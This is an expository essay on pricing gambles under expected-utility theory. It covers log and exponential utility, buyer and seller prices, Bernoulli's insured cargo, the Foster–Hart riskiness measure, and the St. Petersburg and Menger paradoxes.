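Under constant absolute risk aversion, the price depends only on the payoff and on a, not on wealth, and it is the same for buyers and sellers. Zbăganu and Rădulescu give this result, and Lewandowski proves the converse, that the two prices are equal and independent of wealth only under constant absolute risk aversion. Within expected-utility theory, any gap between B and S therefore comes from the effect of wealth on risk aversion.

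If a = 0.01, which is the absolute risk aversion of a log-utility agent with 100, an exponential-utility buyer should pay up to 37.99 for the ticket. This is close to the 38.20 that a log-utility buyer with 100 should pay. But the exponential-utility price is also 37.99 for a buyer with 10, who would have to go into debt to pay it, and for a buyer with 10,000. Under log utility, these two buyers should pay up to 9.01 and 49.88, respectively.

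Exponential utility is convenient when wealth is unknown or barely changes. It is a poor model of how an agent's prices should respond to large changes in wealth, because the prices it gives don't depend on wealth.

### Doubling both wealth and payoff

Under log utility, relative risk aversion, w·A(w), is 1 at every level of wealth. If a risk is a fixed share of wealth, the amount the agent should give up to avoid it is therefore also a fixed share. For example, an agent with an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of their wealth should be willing to give up about 0.5% of it to avoid the risk, whether they have a hundred or a million.

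For prices, constant relative risk aversion means that doubling both wealth and the payoff doubles B and S. Under log utility, the proof takes one line. If we multiply wealth, payoff and price by the same positive number λ, then

ln(λW + λX − λB) = ln λ + ln(W + X − B).

Multiplying wealth, the payoff and the price B by λ adds ln λ to both sides of the buying equation, so if B solved the original equation, λB solves the new one. The same reasoning applies to the selling equation. Under square-root utility, which has a relative risk aversion of ½, the scaling multiplies every utility by √λ, so the equations still hold. Lewandowski proves that only utility functions with constant relative risk aversion have this scaling property.

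If wealth and the prize are multiplied by the same number, so are the buying and selling prices. The table for the 100-or-nothing ticket therefore also covers tickets with other prizes. Suppose someone with 5,000 is offered an even chance of 10,000. Both amounts are a hundred times those for a buyer with 50 and a prize of 100, so the prices are also a hundred times as large. The buying price is about 2,929 and the selling price is about 3,660.

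Scaling also shows why prices approach the average as wealth grows. A buyer with 1,000 should pay ten times as much for the 100-or-nothing ticket as a buyer with 100 should pay for a 10-or-nothing ticket. Becoming ten times richer therefore has the same effect on the price, as a share of the prize, as making the ticket ten times smaller.

The flattening in the table follows from a proof by Lewandowski that under constant relative risk aversion, both prices are strictly concave functions of wealth. For example, the selling prices for owners with 50 and 100 in other wealth average 39.01. By this result, an owner with 75 should ask for more than that.

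We can show this under log utility by dividing each owner's final wealth if they keep the ticket by their wealth if they sell it. For the owners with 50 and 100, the logarithm of this ratio averages zero when the sale is at their own selling price. If the owner with 75 sells at 39.01, their ratio in each outcome is a weighted average of the other two owners' ratios. Because the logarithm is concave, the average logarithm of their ratio is above zero, so they would rather keep the ticket than sell at 39.01. Their selling price is 39.56.

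Under log utility, the buyer's and seller's prices are equal if they are stated as ratios instead of sums of money. Lewandowski calls these ratios buying and selling "return prices". An owner with 100 in other wealth should give up the ticket only if that 100 grows to at least 141.42, a factor of √2. A buyer with 100 who pays by dividing their final wealth by some factor should accept a factor of at most √2. At that factor, the buyer would end with 70.71 or 141.42, whose geometric mean is 100. Exponential utility has the same property for differences in wealth, so its buying and selling prices are equal as sums of money.

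### How fast the gap closes

With prices in money, the gap under log utility shrinks quickly as wealth grows. Since B(W) = S(W − B(W)), the gap S(W) − B(W) is the amount by which the selling price rises when wealth goes from W − B to W. For a rich agent, this is about B times the slope of S. From Pratt's approximation, S is roughly m − σ²/(2W) at high wealth, which has a slope of σ²/(2W²), and B is close to m. So

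S − B ≈ m·σ²/(2W²).

The gap is about the payoff's mean times its variance, divided by twice the square of wealth. For the ticket, this is 62,500/W². At W = 10,000 the approximation gives 0.000625, and the true gap is 0.000620. At W = 1,000 it gives 0.063, and the true gap is 0.058. At W = 100 it gives 6.25, almost twice the true gap of 3.22, so the approximation is useful only for agents whose wealth is many times the prize.

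The risk premium shrinks in proportion to 1/W and the gap between the buying and selling prices in proportion to 1/W², so the gap becomes negligible first. At W = 1,000, an agent should still subtract about 1.2 from the ticket's average payoff for risk, but the buying and selling prices differ by only 0.06.

The gap between the buying and selling prices is large for poor agents. Lewandowski calculates that at a wealth of 43.94, a log-utility agent's selling price for this ticket is 30% above their buying price. The percentage is higher at any lower wealth. In money, the gap is widest at a wealth of about 10, where it is 14.16. Below that wealth it narrows, because both prices approach zero.

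A gap this large can change which of two tickets looks more valuable. Lewandowski compares the 100-or-nothing ticket with a safer one that pays 40 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. A log-utility owner with 20 in other wealth should ask at least 28.99 for the 100-or-nothing ticket and 25.59 for the safer one. But a buyer with 20 should pay at most 16.15 for the 100-or-nothing ticket and 17.86 for the safer one. Because the buyer has only 20 to pay from, a loss would leave them with very little, and the safer ticket loses half as often. This reversal happens only at wealth levels between 10.58 and 34.21. Below that range, both buyers and sellers should price the safer ticket higher, and above it, both should price the 100-or-nothing ticket higher.

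## How rich must an agent be to accept a given price?

Sellers usually name a price, and the buyer decides whether to accept it. Under log utility the buying price rises with wealth, so each price has a critical wealth, R, at which the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing. An agent should buy if its wealth is above R and refuse if it is below.

The simplest case is an even chance of gaining a or losing b. An agent with R ends with R + a or R − b, and is indifferent if the geometric mean of these is R:

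(R + a)(R − b) = R².

Multiplying out and cancelling R² leaves R(a − b) = ab, so

R = ab/(a − b).

Solving the same equation for b gives Bernoulli's formula for the largest stake, W·a/(W + a). If a is no larger than b, no positive W solves the equation, and a log-utility agent should refuse the gamble at any wealth.

For an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 100, R is 12,000/20 = 600. If the gain is only 105, R rises to 10,500/5 = 2,100. The critical wealth is very sensitive to the gain here because the formula divides by the small difference between a and b. But 2,100 is still not much money, so log utility can't explain why someone with 50,000 would turn down the second gamble. The economist Matthew Rabin used refusals of this kind to make a general argument against expected-utility explanations.

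Gambles with more outcomes rarely have such a simple formula, but Pratt's approximation gives an estimate. The approximate buying price, m − σ²/(2W), is zero when W = σ²/(2m), which is 605 for the first gamble and 2,101 for the second. The estimate is accurate when the average gain is small compared with the possible gains and losses.

Buying the ticket that pays 100 or nothing at a price p is an even chance of gaining 100 − p or losing p. Its critical wealth is therefore

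R = p(100 − p)/(100 − 2p).

At a price of 38.20, R is 100, which agrees with the buying price for that wealth. R rises to 247.5 at a price of 45 and to 1,249.5 at 49. If d = 50 − p is the discount from the average payoff, the formula becomes R = 1,250/d − d/2. Halving a small discount therefore roughly doubles the wealth a buyer needs, and at a price of 50 no amount of wealth is enough.

### Bernoulli's insured cargo

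Bernoulli used critical wealth to decide who should buy insurance and who should sell it. In his example, Caius, a merchant in St. Petersburg, has bought goods in Amsterdam that he could sell at home for 10,000 rubles. Five in a hundred ships are lost on the voyage at that time of year, so the average loss is 500 rubles. The cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles, which Caius thinks is outrageous. Bernoulli asked how rich Caius must be to do without it.

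Let x be his wealth apart from the cargo. Without insurance he ends with x + 10,000 if the ship arrives and x if it sinks. With insurance he ends with x + 9,200 either way. He is indifferent if

(x + 10,000)^0.95 · x^0.05 = x + 9,200,

which Bernoulli solved to get x ≈ 5,043. Caius should insure if his other wealth is less than that, and bear the risk himself if it is more.

An insurer with wealth y who takes the 800 ends with y + 800 if the ship arrives and y − 9,200 if it sinks. The insurer is indifferent if

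(y + 800)^0.95 · (y − 9,200)^0.05 = y.

The solution is y ≈ 14,243, which Bernoulli remarked could be found without further calculation. Substituting y = x + 9,200 turns the insurer's equation into the merchant's, whose solution is x ≈ 5,043, so y ≈ 5,043 + 9,200.

At a premium of 600, the merchant should buy insurance if he has less than 20,478 in other wealth, and an insurer should sell it only if he has at least 29,878. A lower premium makes the trade worthwhile for more merchants but fewer insurers. No insurer acting alone, however rich, should accept less than 500, because that is the average loss.

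### Why both sides gain

The two equations in the insurance problem are the selling and buying equations for a payoff that is never positive. Let the payoff X be −10,000 with probability 5% and zero otherwise. The merchant already bears this risk, and his wealth including the cargo is W = x + 10,000. If he insures at the highest premium he should accept, he has W minus that premium, which must equal W + S, where S is his selling price for X. The premium is therefore −S.

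The insurer doesn't have the risk yet, so it is in a buyer's position. The lowest fee it should accept is therefore −B, a buying price with the sign reversed.

The two critical wealths differ by exactly 9,200 because of the identity B(W) = S(W − B(W)). An insurer who starts with 14,243 and takes the 800 fee holds 15,043 and will lose 10,000 if the ship sinks. An uninsured merchant with 5,043 and a cargo worth 10,000 is in the same position.

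*Utility theory and insurance* (2008), a chapter of an actuarial textbook, states that if the customer's maximum premium is above the insurer's minimum, any premium in between raises the expected utility of both. Suppose Caius has 3,000 rubles besides the cargo and the insurer has 50,000. Under log utility, Caius should pay up to 919 rubles and the insurer should ask for at least 554. At a premium of 800, Caius loses 300 on average and the insurer gains 300. But the contract is worth as much to Caius as a sure gain of 119, and to the insurer as a sure gain of 246.

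The insurer doesn't have to be much richer than the merchant for insurance to benefit both. If both have log utility, some premium benefits both exactly when the insurer's wealth is more than the merchant's certainty equivalent. At the highest premium the merchant would accept, an insurer with wealth equal to that certainty equivalent would break even, and a richer one would gain. Bernoulli's conclusion that this sort of insurance benefits everyone concerned is true of the people who should sign the contract, but a merchant with 50,000 in other wealth would be worse off buying insurance at 800.

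Peters and Adamou (2015) worked through a similar contract in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*. A shipowner with $100,000 expects to make $4,000 on a voyage, but has a 5% chance of losing a ship that costs $30,000 to replace. An insurer with $1,000,000 offers to cover the ship and the lost profit for $1,800. The average claim is $1,700, so the owner would refuse if he cared only about average wealth. If the insurer did too, no fee would benefit both, because any average gain to one is an average loss to the other. If both maximize expected log wealth instead, they should sign, and any fee between about $1,728 and $2,038 would benefit both. Peters and Adamou interpret the logarithm as a growth rate of wealth over time rather than as a utility, but this gives the same fees.

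An insurer that cares only about average profit behaves almost identically to one with log utility if each possible claim is tiny compared with its wealth. If a claim could exceed everything the insurer has, the profit-maximiser would still sign as long as the fee was above the average claim, and would go bankrupt if the loss occurred. An insurer with log utility would refuse any contract that could bankrupt it, so Bernoulli's insurer would not accept the fee of 800 if it had 9,200 or less.

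### A rule for avoiding ruin

Dean Foster, a statistician, and Sergiu Hart, a game theorist, gave critical wealth a justification that doesn't start from a utility function. In *An Operational Measure of Riskiness* (2009), they consider gambles whose average is positive but which can lose money. Here g is the net change in wealth, so any price is already subtracted. For each gamble with finitely many outcomes, they define R as the solution of

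E[ln(1 + g/R)] = 0.

Adding ln R to both sides gives E[ln(R + g)] = ln R, so R is the critical wealth of a log-utility agent. Foster and Hart call R the riskiness of the gamble. It is an amount of money that depends only on the gamble.

The theorem is about an agent who faces one gamble after another and never borrows. The agent accepts a gamble g only if the agent's wealth is at least a threshold Q(g), which doubles when all the gains and losses double. Foster and Hart proved that such a rule guarantees no bankruptcy, meaning that wealth does not shrink towards zero in the long run, whatever the sequence of gambles, if and only if Q(g) is at least R(g) for every gamble. To have this guarantee, the agent must therefore refuse every gamble that log utility refuses.

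Setting the threshold Q(g) below R(g) for even one gamble g is dangerous, because someone could keep offering the agent copies of g, scaled so that the agent's wealth is always exactly at the threshold. The agent accepts every time, and each round multiplies wealth by 1 + g/Q. Since Q is less than R, the average logarithm of this factor is negative. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of wealth falls without limit, so wealth goes to zero.

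Conversely, an agent who accepts only at or above R never takes a gamble that lowers the expected logarithm of wealth. Foster and Hart assume that every gamble on offer is a multiple of one from a finite set, which limits how far the logarithm can move in a round. Since the logarithm moves in limited steps and never falls on average, it can't go to minus infinity, so wealth can't shrink to zero.

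Their example is an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 100, for which R is 600. Three agents each start with 1,000 and set wealth thresholds of 200, 600 and 1,000, respectively, for accepting this gamble. In each round, each agent gets the largest multiple of it that their rule allows.

| Threshold | Change if the agent wins | Change if the agent loses | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
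| 200 | +60% | −50% | 0.014 |
| 600 | +20% | −16.7% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | +12% | −10% | 1,489 |

The median outcome has 50 wins and 50 losses. With a threshold of 200, a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.6 · 0.5 = 0.8, so fifty such pairs leave the agent with almost nothing. Yet the agent's average wealth grows by 5% a round, to about 131,500 after 100 rounds. Almost everyone who follows the rule is ruined, and a few very lucky runs account for the high average.

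With a threshold of 600, a win and a loss cancel exactly. Wealth fluctuates without tending to zero, but over an unlimited number of rounds it is certain to fall below 1 at some point before recovering. "No bankruptcy" in the theorem therefore means only that wealth doesn't slide permanently to zero, and losses of any size can still occur along the way.

### Why relative risk aversion must be at least 1

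The theorem applies to an agent with constant relative risk aversion, because they follow a threshold rule in which critical wealth doubles when the gamble doubles. With square-root utility, whose relative risk aversion is ½, the critical wealth for the +120/−100 gamble is 302.5. If the gamble were rescaled each round to keep this agent at the threshold, their median wealth after 100 rounds would be about 3.5% of what they started with. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the critical wealth is 1,200, twice that of log utility. Critical wealth rises with relative risk aversion, so these agents are safe from bankruptcy only if their relative risk aversion is at least 1.

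*A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness* (Foster and Hart, 2013) derives the same bound without considering whether a sequence of gambles could ruin the agent. It starts from four conditions on the minimum wealth needed to accept a gamble. Three of them are that this minimum should depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities, double if the gamble doubles, and rise if any gain gets smaller or any loss gets larger.

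The fourth condition concerns gambles played in stages. Suppose a gamble pays 200 or loses 100, and requires wealth of 500. After a win, the agent plays a second gamble that requires 700, and after a loss, one that requires 400. An agent who starts with 500 will have exactly the required wealth at the second stage either way. The condition is that the two-stage gamble should also require 500.

The only requirements that meet all four conditions are the critical wealths of agents with constant relative risk aversion of at least 1. Among these agents, the one with log utility has the lowest critical wealth for every gamble.

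Square-root utility fails because some gambles have no critical wealth under it. A buyer with less than 25 should be willing to pay everything they have for the 100-or-nothing ticket, and a richer buyer should be willing to pay at least 25. If the ticket costs 20, anyone who has 20 should therefore buy it, so the only possible cutoff is 20. But the third condition requires the cutoff to rise when the prize shrinks, and this one would stay at 20 if the prize were a little smaller.

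If the fourth condition ignores changes in wealth between the stages, it leads instead to the index Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008. Their index is 1/a, where a is the absolute risk aversion at which an exponential-utility agent is indifferent to the gamble. For the +120/−100 gamble it is about 602, close to R, but it isn't a wealth at which anyone should start accepting, because an exponential-utility agent makes the same decision about a given gamble at every wealth.

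### Limits and criticism

The guarantee has to hold against the worst possible sequence of gambles. A careless agent can be ruined by a sequence in which the gambles shrink as the agent gets poorer, so that there is always another one small enough to accept. Few people face gambles that adjust to their wealth in this way. The theorem gives no reason to refuse a gamble that the agent will face only once, and an agent with a salary can rebuild after a loss that would cripple someone living off their savings.

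The theorem also gives only a condition for refusing a gamble. A rule that refuses every gamble avoids bankruptcy too, and so does one that accepts the +120/−100 gamble only at a wealth of a million or more. An agent needs log utility itself, or some other reason to want the gamble, to justify accepting at 600. Growth can't be that reason, because an agent who accepts at 600 has flat median wealth, and one who wanted the fastest growth would need 1,200 to take this gamble at full size.

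Some gambles have no solution for R. *The Foster–Hart measure of riskiness for general gambles* (Riedel and Hellmann, 2015) considers a gamble that is equally likely to bring any amount between −100 and 200. An agent with 100, the least that covers the largest loss, would end with some amount between 0 and 300. The geometric mean of this range is 300/e, or about 110, so a log-utility agent with 100 should already accept. Losing almost everything greatly reduces log utility, but here it is too unlikely to outweigh the gains.

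Riedel and Hellmann approximate this gamble with gambles that have equally spaced, equally likely outcomes. With two outcomes, −100 and 200, R is 200. With five it is 119.46, and with 21 it is 101.20. They therefore propose using the largest loss as the riskiness when the equation has no solution, and show that the guarantee against bankruptcy still holds.

If the worst outcome stays at −100, the riskiness is therefore 100 for any best outcome above about 172, even one in the millions. Riedel and Hellmann concede that this looks undesirable, but argue that losses matter far more than gains if the aim is to stay solvent. Their argument is fair for a solvency threshold, but it also implies that R is a poor guide to how attractive a gamble is.

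Chew and Sagi raise a related objection in *A critical look at the Aumann-Serrano and Foster-Hart measures of riskiness* (2022). They show that choosing between assets by weighing average return against either measure of riskiness violates expected-utility theory and generally fails to select the portfolios that are best for the investors whose preferences were supposed to justify the measures. They also doubt that the measures are practical for managing risk.

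Despite the objection, critical wealth still works as a test of a single offer. Halving the +120/−100 gamble halves its critical wealth R to 300, but a log-utility agent with 10,000 should still prefer the full gamble, which is worth 9.40 to them, to the half-sized one, which is worth 4.85. To choose between two acceptable gambles, an agent has to compare their certainty equivalents at the agent's actual wealth.

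## What if the prize has no upper limit, or the agent could lose everything?

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, wrote to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort about a gamble with no largest prize. Its average payoff is infinite, but no sensible person would pay much for it. Daniel credited this puzzle with inspiring his theory. His version, which uses a coin, became known as the St. Petersburg game, after the academy that published his paper.

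### The St. Petersburg game

Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if this happens on the first toss, 2 ducats if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth, and so on. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹, so every possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value:

½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum grows without limit. Someone who priced gambles by their average payoff would pay any amount to take Paul's place, but Nicolaus thought that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell it for 20 ducats. A buyer at that price would lose money 31 times out of 32, because only a prize of 32 ducats or more covers the price, and winning one requires the first five tosses to be tails.

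Under log utility the game has a finite value. For an owner with no other wealth, the logarithm of the prize is (n − 1)·ln 2, and its average is

E[ln X] = ln 2 · (½·0 + ¼·1 + ⅛·2 + 1/16·3 + …) = ln 2.

The sum in brackets is the average number of tails before the first head, which is 1. It converges because each extra tail raises the logarithm of the prize by the same amount but halves the probability. The certainty equivalent is therefore exactly 2 ducats.

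Having other wealth doesn't change the convergence, since ln(W + X) is close to ln X once the prize is much larger than W. Bernoulli put the game's value to its owner at about 3 ducats for someone with 10, 4 for someone with 100 and 6 for someone with 1,000. Solving his equations more precisely, for buyers as well as owners, gives these prices:

| Wealth W | Selling price S | Buying price B |
|---|---|---|
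| 0 | 2 | nothing to pay with |
| 10 | 3.04 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.97 | 5.97 |

Bernoulli remarked that a buyer would need a tremendous fortune to pay 20 ducats, but he didn't calculate it. Prizes far below the buyer's wealth are worth nearly their average, which is half a ducat each, and prizes far above it add little. About log₂ W of the prizes are smaller than W, so the price should be roughly half that number. For large W, the full calculation gives

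B ≈ ½·log₂ W + 0.97.

Doubling a large fortune therefore adds only half a ducat to the price. A buyer with a million ducats should pay about 10.94, and the price reaches 20 at a wealth of about 290 billion.

### Cramer's two answers

Gabriel Cramer had proposed two solutions in his letter of 1728. In the first, he supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 17 million, would please him no more than 2²⁴ itself. The first 24 tosses then contribute half a ducat each, which makes 12. The probability that all of them land tails is 1/2²⁴, and the prize is then worth 2²⁴ ducats to him, which adds 1 more and brings the value of the game to 13 ducats.

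Bernoulli objected that the answer should be 12, because a player with this attitude could ignore everything after the 24th toss. But Cramer's arithmetic was right, because the player still wants to receive a prize above 2²⁴, even though he doesn't care how far above it is.

If the cap is K ducats, where K is a power of 2, Cramer's method gives a price of ½·log₂ K + 1. The formula for a log-utility buyer is almost the same, with the buyer's wealth in place of the cap. A rich buyer with log utility should therefore pay about the average prize, with every prize above the buyer's wealth counted as equal to that wealth. With a cap of 1,000 ducats, the average prize is 5.98 ducats, and a log-utility buyer with 1,000 ducats should pay 5.97.

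Cramer's second solution was to value each prize by its square root. The average square root is

½·√1 + ¼·√2 + ⅛·√4 + … ≈ 1.71,

and the sum of money with that square root is about 2.9 ducats. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2.9 as the expected utility, but it is the price.) Cramer thought that 2.9 was closer than 13 to what ordinary people would pay.

### Menger's faster-growing prizes

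If the prizes grow by the same factor at every toss, square-root utility gives a finite price as long as that factor is less than 4, and log utility gives one for any factor. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger made the prizes grow faster by setting the prize for a first head on toss n to W·exp(2ⁿ) − W, where W is the player's wealth. Winning it brings the player's wealth to W·exp(2ⁿ), whose logarithm is ln W + 2ⁿ. Since the probability of this outcome is 1/2ⁿ, each n adds 1 to the expected gain in log utility, and the sum over all n is infinite. For a player with 100, the first four prizes are about 639, 5,360, 298,000 and 889 million.

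Menger thought it obvious that "no normal person would risk his total fortune" on this game. Peters points out that Menger's example was badly chosen. The smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so anyone who pays their total fortune for a ticket is certain to end up richer.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow summarised Menger's argument as showing that the player would pay any finite amount. Peters disputed this in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), and again with Murray Gell-Mann. A log-utility buyer's price still has a ceiling of W plus the smallest prize, which is about 739 for a buyer with 100 playing Menger's game. Expected utility is infinite at every price below the ceiling, so the buyer should accept any of those prices. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that log utility works for Menger's game after all.

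The buying price is finite, but it can still be absurdly high. Peters also considers a game that pays exp(2ⁿ), regardless of the player's wealth. The first four prizes are about 7, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million. A log-utility buyer with a billion should be willing to pay all of it for a ticket, although the prize will be less than 9 million 15 times out of 16. In the original St. Petersburg game, the same buyer should pay about 16.

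The owner's selling price is infinite, because an owner with log utility should refuse any certain sum, however large. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies to Peters that Menger never claimed anyone would pay an infinite price. Menger was comparing the game with a sum received for certain, which is the comparison that defines the selling price. Varma is right that Peters's objection does not invalidate Menger's mathematics.

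An owner with an infinite selling price would also behave strangely. Every prize in the game is finite, so an owner who plays and wins should want to trade the winnings, however large, for another ticket, and do the same after the next win. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, calls it absurd for someone who bets only to get richer to prefer a wager to every one of its payoffs.

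### Must utility be bounded?

Menger's method produces a game with infinite expected utility for any utility function that has no upper limit. For each n, some level of wealth has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and the game brings the player to that wealth with probability 1/2ⁿ. If utility rises towards a limit that it never reaches, every gamble with finite prizes has an expected utility below the limit, so some finite sum is just as good as the gamble. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded.

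An upper bound on utility can make an agent refuse a small risk of a large loss, however large the possible gain. Consider u(w) = −1/w, which has a relative risk aversion of 2 and is always below zero. Suppose an agent with 1,000,000 can take a gamble with a 0.1% chance of leaving them with 1,000 and a 99.9% chance of making them richer. The bad outcome contributes −0.001/1,000 = −1/1,000,000 to expected utility, which equals the utility of declining the gamble. The good outcome's contribution is also negative, so the agent should refuse no matter how much they could win. An agent with log utility should accept if the gain is more than about 6,940.

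Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that some such drawback is unavoidable. In their terms, a theory is reckless if it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. It is timid if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless or timid, or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Log utility is reckless, and bounding it would make it timid.

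There is also little evidence that the utility of money is bounded. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, agrees with Menger that only bounded utility avoids the paradox, but sees the various solutions as disguised attempts to supply a missing behavioural justification for the bound. Cramer did justify his bound, by saying that he could not enjoy a second 17 million.

### What if nobody can pay?

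A simpler answer to both games is that no real seller can pay such prizes. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argues that no rational person would believe the promised payoff, so the original game is not a valid objection even to pricing by the average payoff. Lynn, in *Daniel Bernoulli’s Utility*, caps the prize at 2³¹ dollars, just above the largest jackpot ever won in the United States, which lowers the average payoff from infinity to $16.50.

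Peters and Gell-Mann make a similar argument against Menger. They say that amounts of money, and anything money could represent, are finite. If wealth has an upper limit, its logarithm has one too, so bounding the utility function separately is unnecessary.

Limiting the prizes greatly changes log-utility prices. Suppose the seller of the exp(2ⁿ) game can pay no more than a trillion. The buyer with a billion should then pay about 370 million for a 1-in-16 chance of the full trillion, which is still bold but no longer absurd. If the good outcome is less likely, paying nearly all of one's wealth can require a prize larger than anything that exists. For a buyer with 100 to pay 99 for a 1% chance of winning, the prize would have to be about 10²⁰⁰.

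Varma objects that physical limits remove the paradox "too easily" and leave nothing interesting to discuss. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds an argument by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson that if the player sees even a tiny chance that the seller can pay, the expected utility is still infinite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. A central bank, for example, could print whatever the winner is owed.

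However, printing more money doesn't create more things to buy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that a "billion billion dollar bill" would cause inflation, which would reduce the value of such prizes. If wealth means purchasing power, a player can reasonably be certain that no ticket will pay more than everything there is to buy. Hájek and Smithson's argument then doesn't apply, because it needs a positive probability of such a payoff. The argument is stronger for prizes other than money, such as Robert Aumann's examples of religious or aesthetic experiences, but the logarithm of wealth was never meant to measure those.

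Menger was therefore right that any utility function with no upper bound gives some conceivable gambles infinite value. A general theory must bound utility, exclude those gambles or accept the infinite values. The choice hardly matters for pricing actual tickets. A utility function that is bounded above could follow the logarithm up to a wealth of 10¹⁵ and then level off. It would give the same price as log utility for any payoff that leaves the agent with less than 10¹⁵.

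### A chance of ending with nothing

As wealth approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so by convention ln 0 = −∞. If the agent has any positive probability of ending up with exactly nothing, the expected logarithm is therefore minus infinity, however good the other outcomes are. The certainty equivalent is then zero, because it is a product of powers of the possible wealth levels and one of those levels is zero.

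Bernoulli accepted this consequence, writing that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton, however great ...". But the consequence leads to odd prices. If someone owns only a ticket that pays 1,000,000 with probability 99.9% and nothing otherwise, then under log utility they should sell it for a single coin.

If the ticket pays 1 when it loses, instead of nothing, its certainty equivalent is

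C = 1,000,000^0.999 · 1^0.001 ≈ 986,279.

If the losing outcome pays one coin instead of nothing, the ticket's value rises from zero to almost a million. The next table varies that payoff and keeps its probability at 0.1%.

| Wealth in the bad outcome | Certainty equivalent C |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 995,405 |
| 1 | 986,279 |
| 0.01 | 981,748 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 783,430 |
| 10⁻²⁹⁵ | 500,035 |
| 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bad outcome by ten multiplies C by 10^(−0.001), which reduces it by only 0.23%. To cut C to half a million, the bad outcome has to shrink to about 10⁻²⁹⁵, far less than the value of an atom of gold. C does approach zero as the bad outcome does, but nearly all of the fall happens at amounts of money too small to exist.

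Log utility therefore implies extreme caution only about outcomes of exactly zero. An agent with 1,000,000 who faces a 0.1% chance of being left with one cent should pay up to about 18,000 to avoid that risk. This is a lot for a risk with an expected loss of 1,000, but it is still an ordinary insurance decision.

### How to model ruin

Because 0 and 0.01 give such different answers, anyone who uses log utility has to decide what losing everything would mean. Under Bernoulli's broad definition of wealth, which includes earning power, everyone has some wealth unless they starve to death. If a bankrupt engineer's future earnings are worth 10,000 after subtracting all debts, then their wealth in the bad outcome is 10,000.

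This number affects the price even if it is well above zero. An agent with a 99.9% chance of keeping 1,000,000 should pay up to 4,595 to remove the remaining risk if the bad outcome would leave it with 10,000, and up to 13,721 if it would leave it with 1. The average loss is about 1,000 in both cases. A sensible check is to calculate the price for several plausible values of the bad outcome and see how much it changes.

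Entering zero as a possible final wealth also makes it impossible to compare risks. A 0.1% chance of ending with nothing and a 50% chance both give C = 0, so log utility doesn't rank the first above the second. If every option carries some tiny chance of total loss, as most real options do, the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

One could ignore chances that are small enough. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in 1777, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he chose it because that was about the chance of a healthy 56-year-old man dying within a day, which such a man disregards. But under log utility, any fixed threshold causes a jump in how much an agent should pay to avoid losing everything. With Buffon's threshold, they should pay nothing to remove a 1-in-10,001 chance of having zero wealth, but almost everything they own to remove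 a 1-in-9,999 chance.

Buffon's example also shows why death must be modeled separately. People accept small risks of dying for modest benefits, such as when driving to work, so they can't be treating death as infinitely bad. Its effect on their choices has little to do with how much money they would have left. A model that includes death should give it its own finite utility, not the logarithm of zero.

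A trading account with no outside source of funds comes closer to a true zero. Peters and Gell-Mann describe zero wealth as an absorbing state, meaning that an agent whose gains and losses are always a share of current wealth can reach it but never leave. An account at zero can't take the next good bet, so a rule against ever staking all of it makes sense. But an account that falls from a million to one cent is also finished in practice, and under log utility, a 0.1% chance of this is equivalent to a certain loss of less than 2%. If the account must keep at least 50,000 to continue trading, its owner should state that requirement directly.

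Higher relative risk aversion also gives more weight to disasters that leave the agent with some wealth, but it makes the certainty equivalent depend much more on how much wealth the bad outcome is assumed to leave. With u(w) = −1/w, a gamble with a 99.9% chance of 1,000,000 and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 has a certainty equivalent of about 910,000. If the bad outcome is 1 instead, the certainty equivalent is only 999.

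## How do quantity, other risks and the chance to hedge change the price?

So far the agent has traded one whole ticket, faced no other risk and had no way to hedge the ticket. Most real agents can choose how much of a payoff to take, already face other risks, and can hedge some of their risks. This section uses a log-utility agent with wealth of 100 and the ticket that pays 100 or nothing to show how each of these changes the price.

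### A tenth of a ticket, or ten tickets

Suppose the agent can buy any number of tickets, k, all on the same coin. Together they pay 100k or nothing, so the buying equation gives a total price of

B = W + 50k − √(W² + 2,500k²).

| Tickets | Total price | Price per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.875 | 48.75 |
| 0.5 | 21.92 | 43.84 |
| 1 | 38.20 | 38.20 |
| 2 | 58.58 | 29.29 |
| 10 | 90.10 | 9.01 |
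| 100 | 99.00 | 0.99 |

The more tickets the agent buys, the less each one is worth. An agent with a wealth of 100 would pay less than 100 for any number of tickets, because it never stakes everything on a coin that might land tails. By the scaling property, the price per ticket is the same for ten tickets with a wealth of 100 as for one ticket with a wealth of 10.

Henderson and Hobson (2004), in *Utility Indifference Pricing*, point out that concave utility always makes an investor unwilling to pay twice as much for twice as many units. It also makes sellers ask for more than double. Their seller issues the payoff, which means promising to pay it to someone else without owning it. A log-utility agent with 100 should ask at least 61.80 to issue one ticket and 141.42 to issue two.

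A tenth of a ticket is worth almost its average payoff of 5. To see what happens as the share shrinks further, let Y be the agent's wealth without the payoff, which may itself be uncertain, and let b be the price of a small share ε of X. The buying equation is

E[u(Y + εX − b)] = E[u(Y)].

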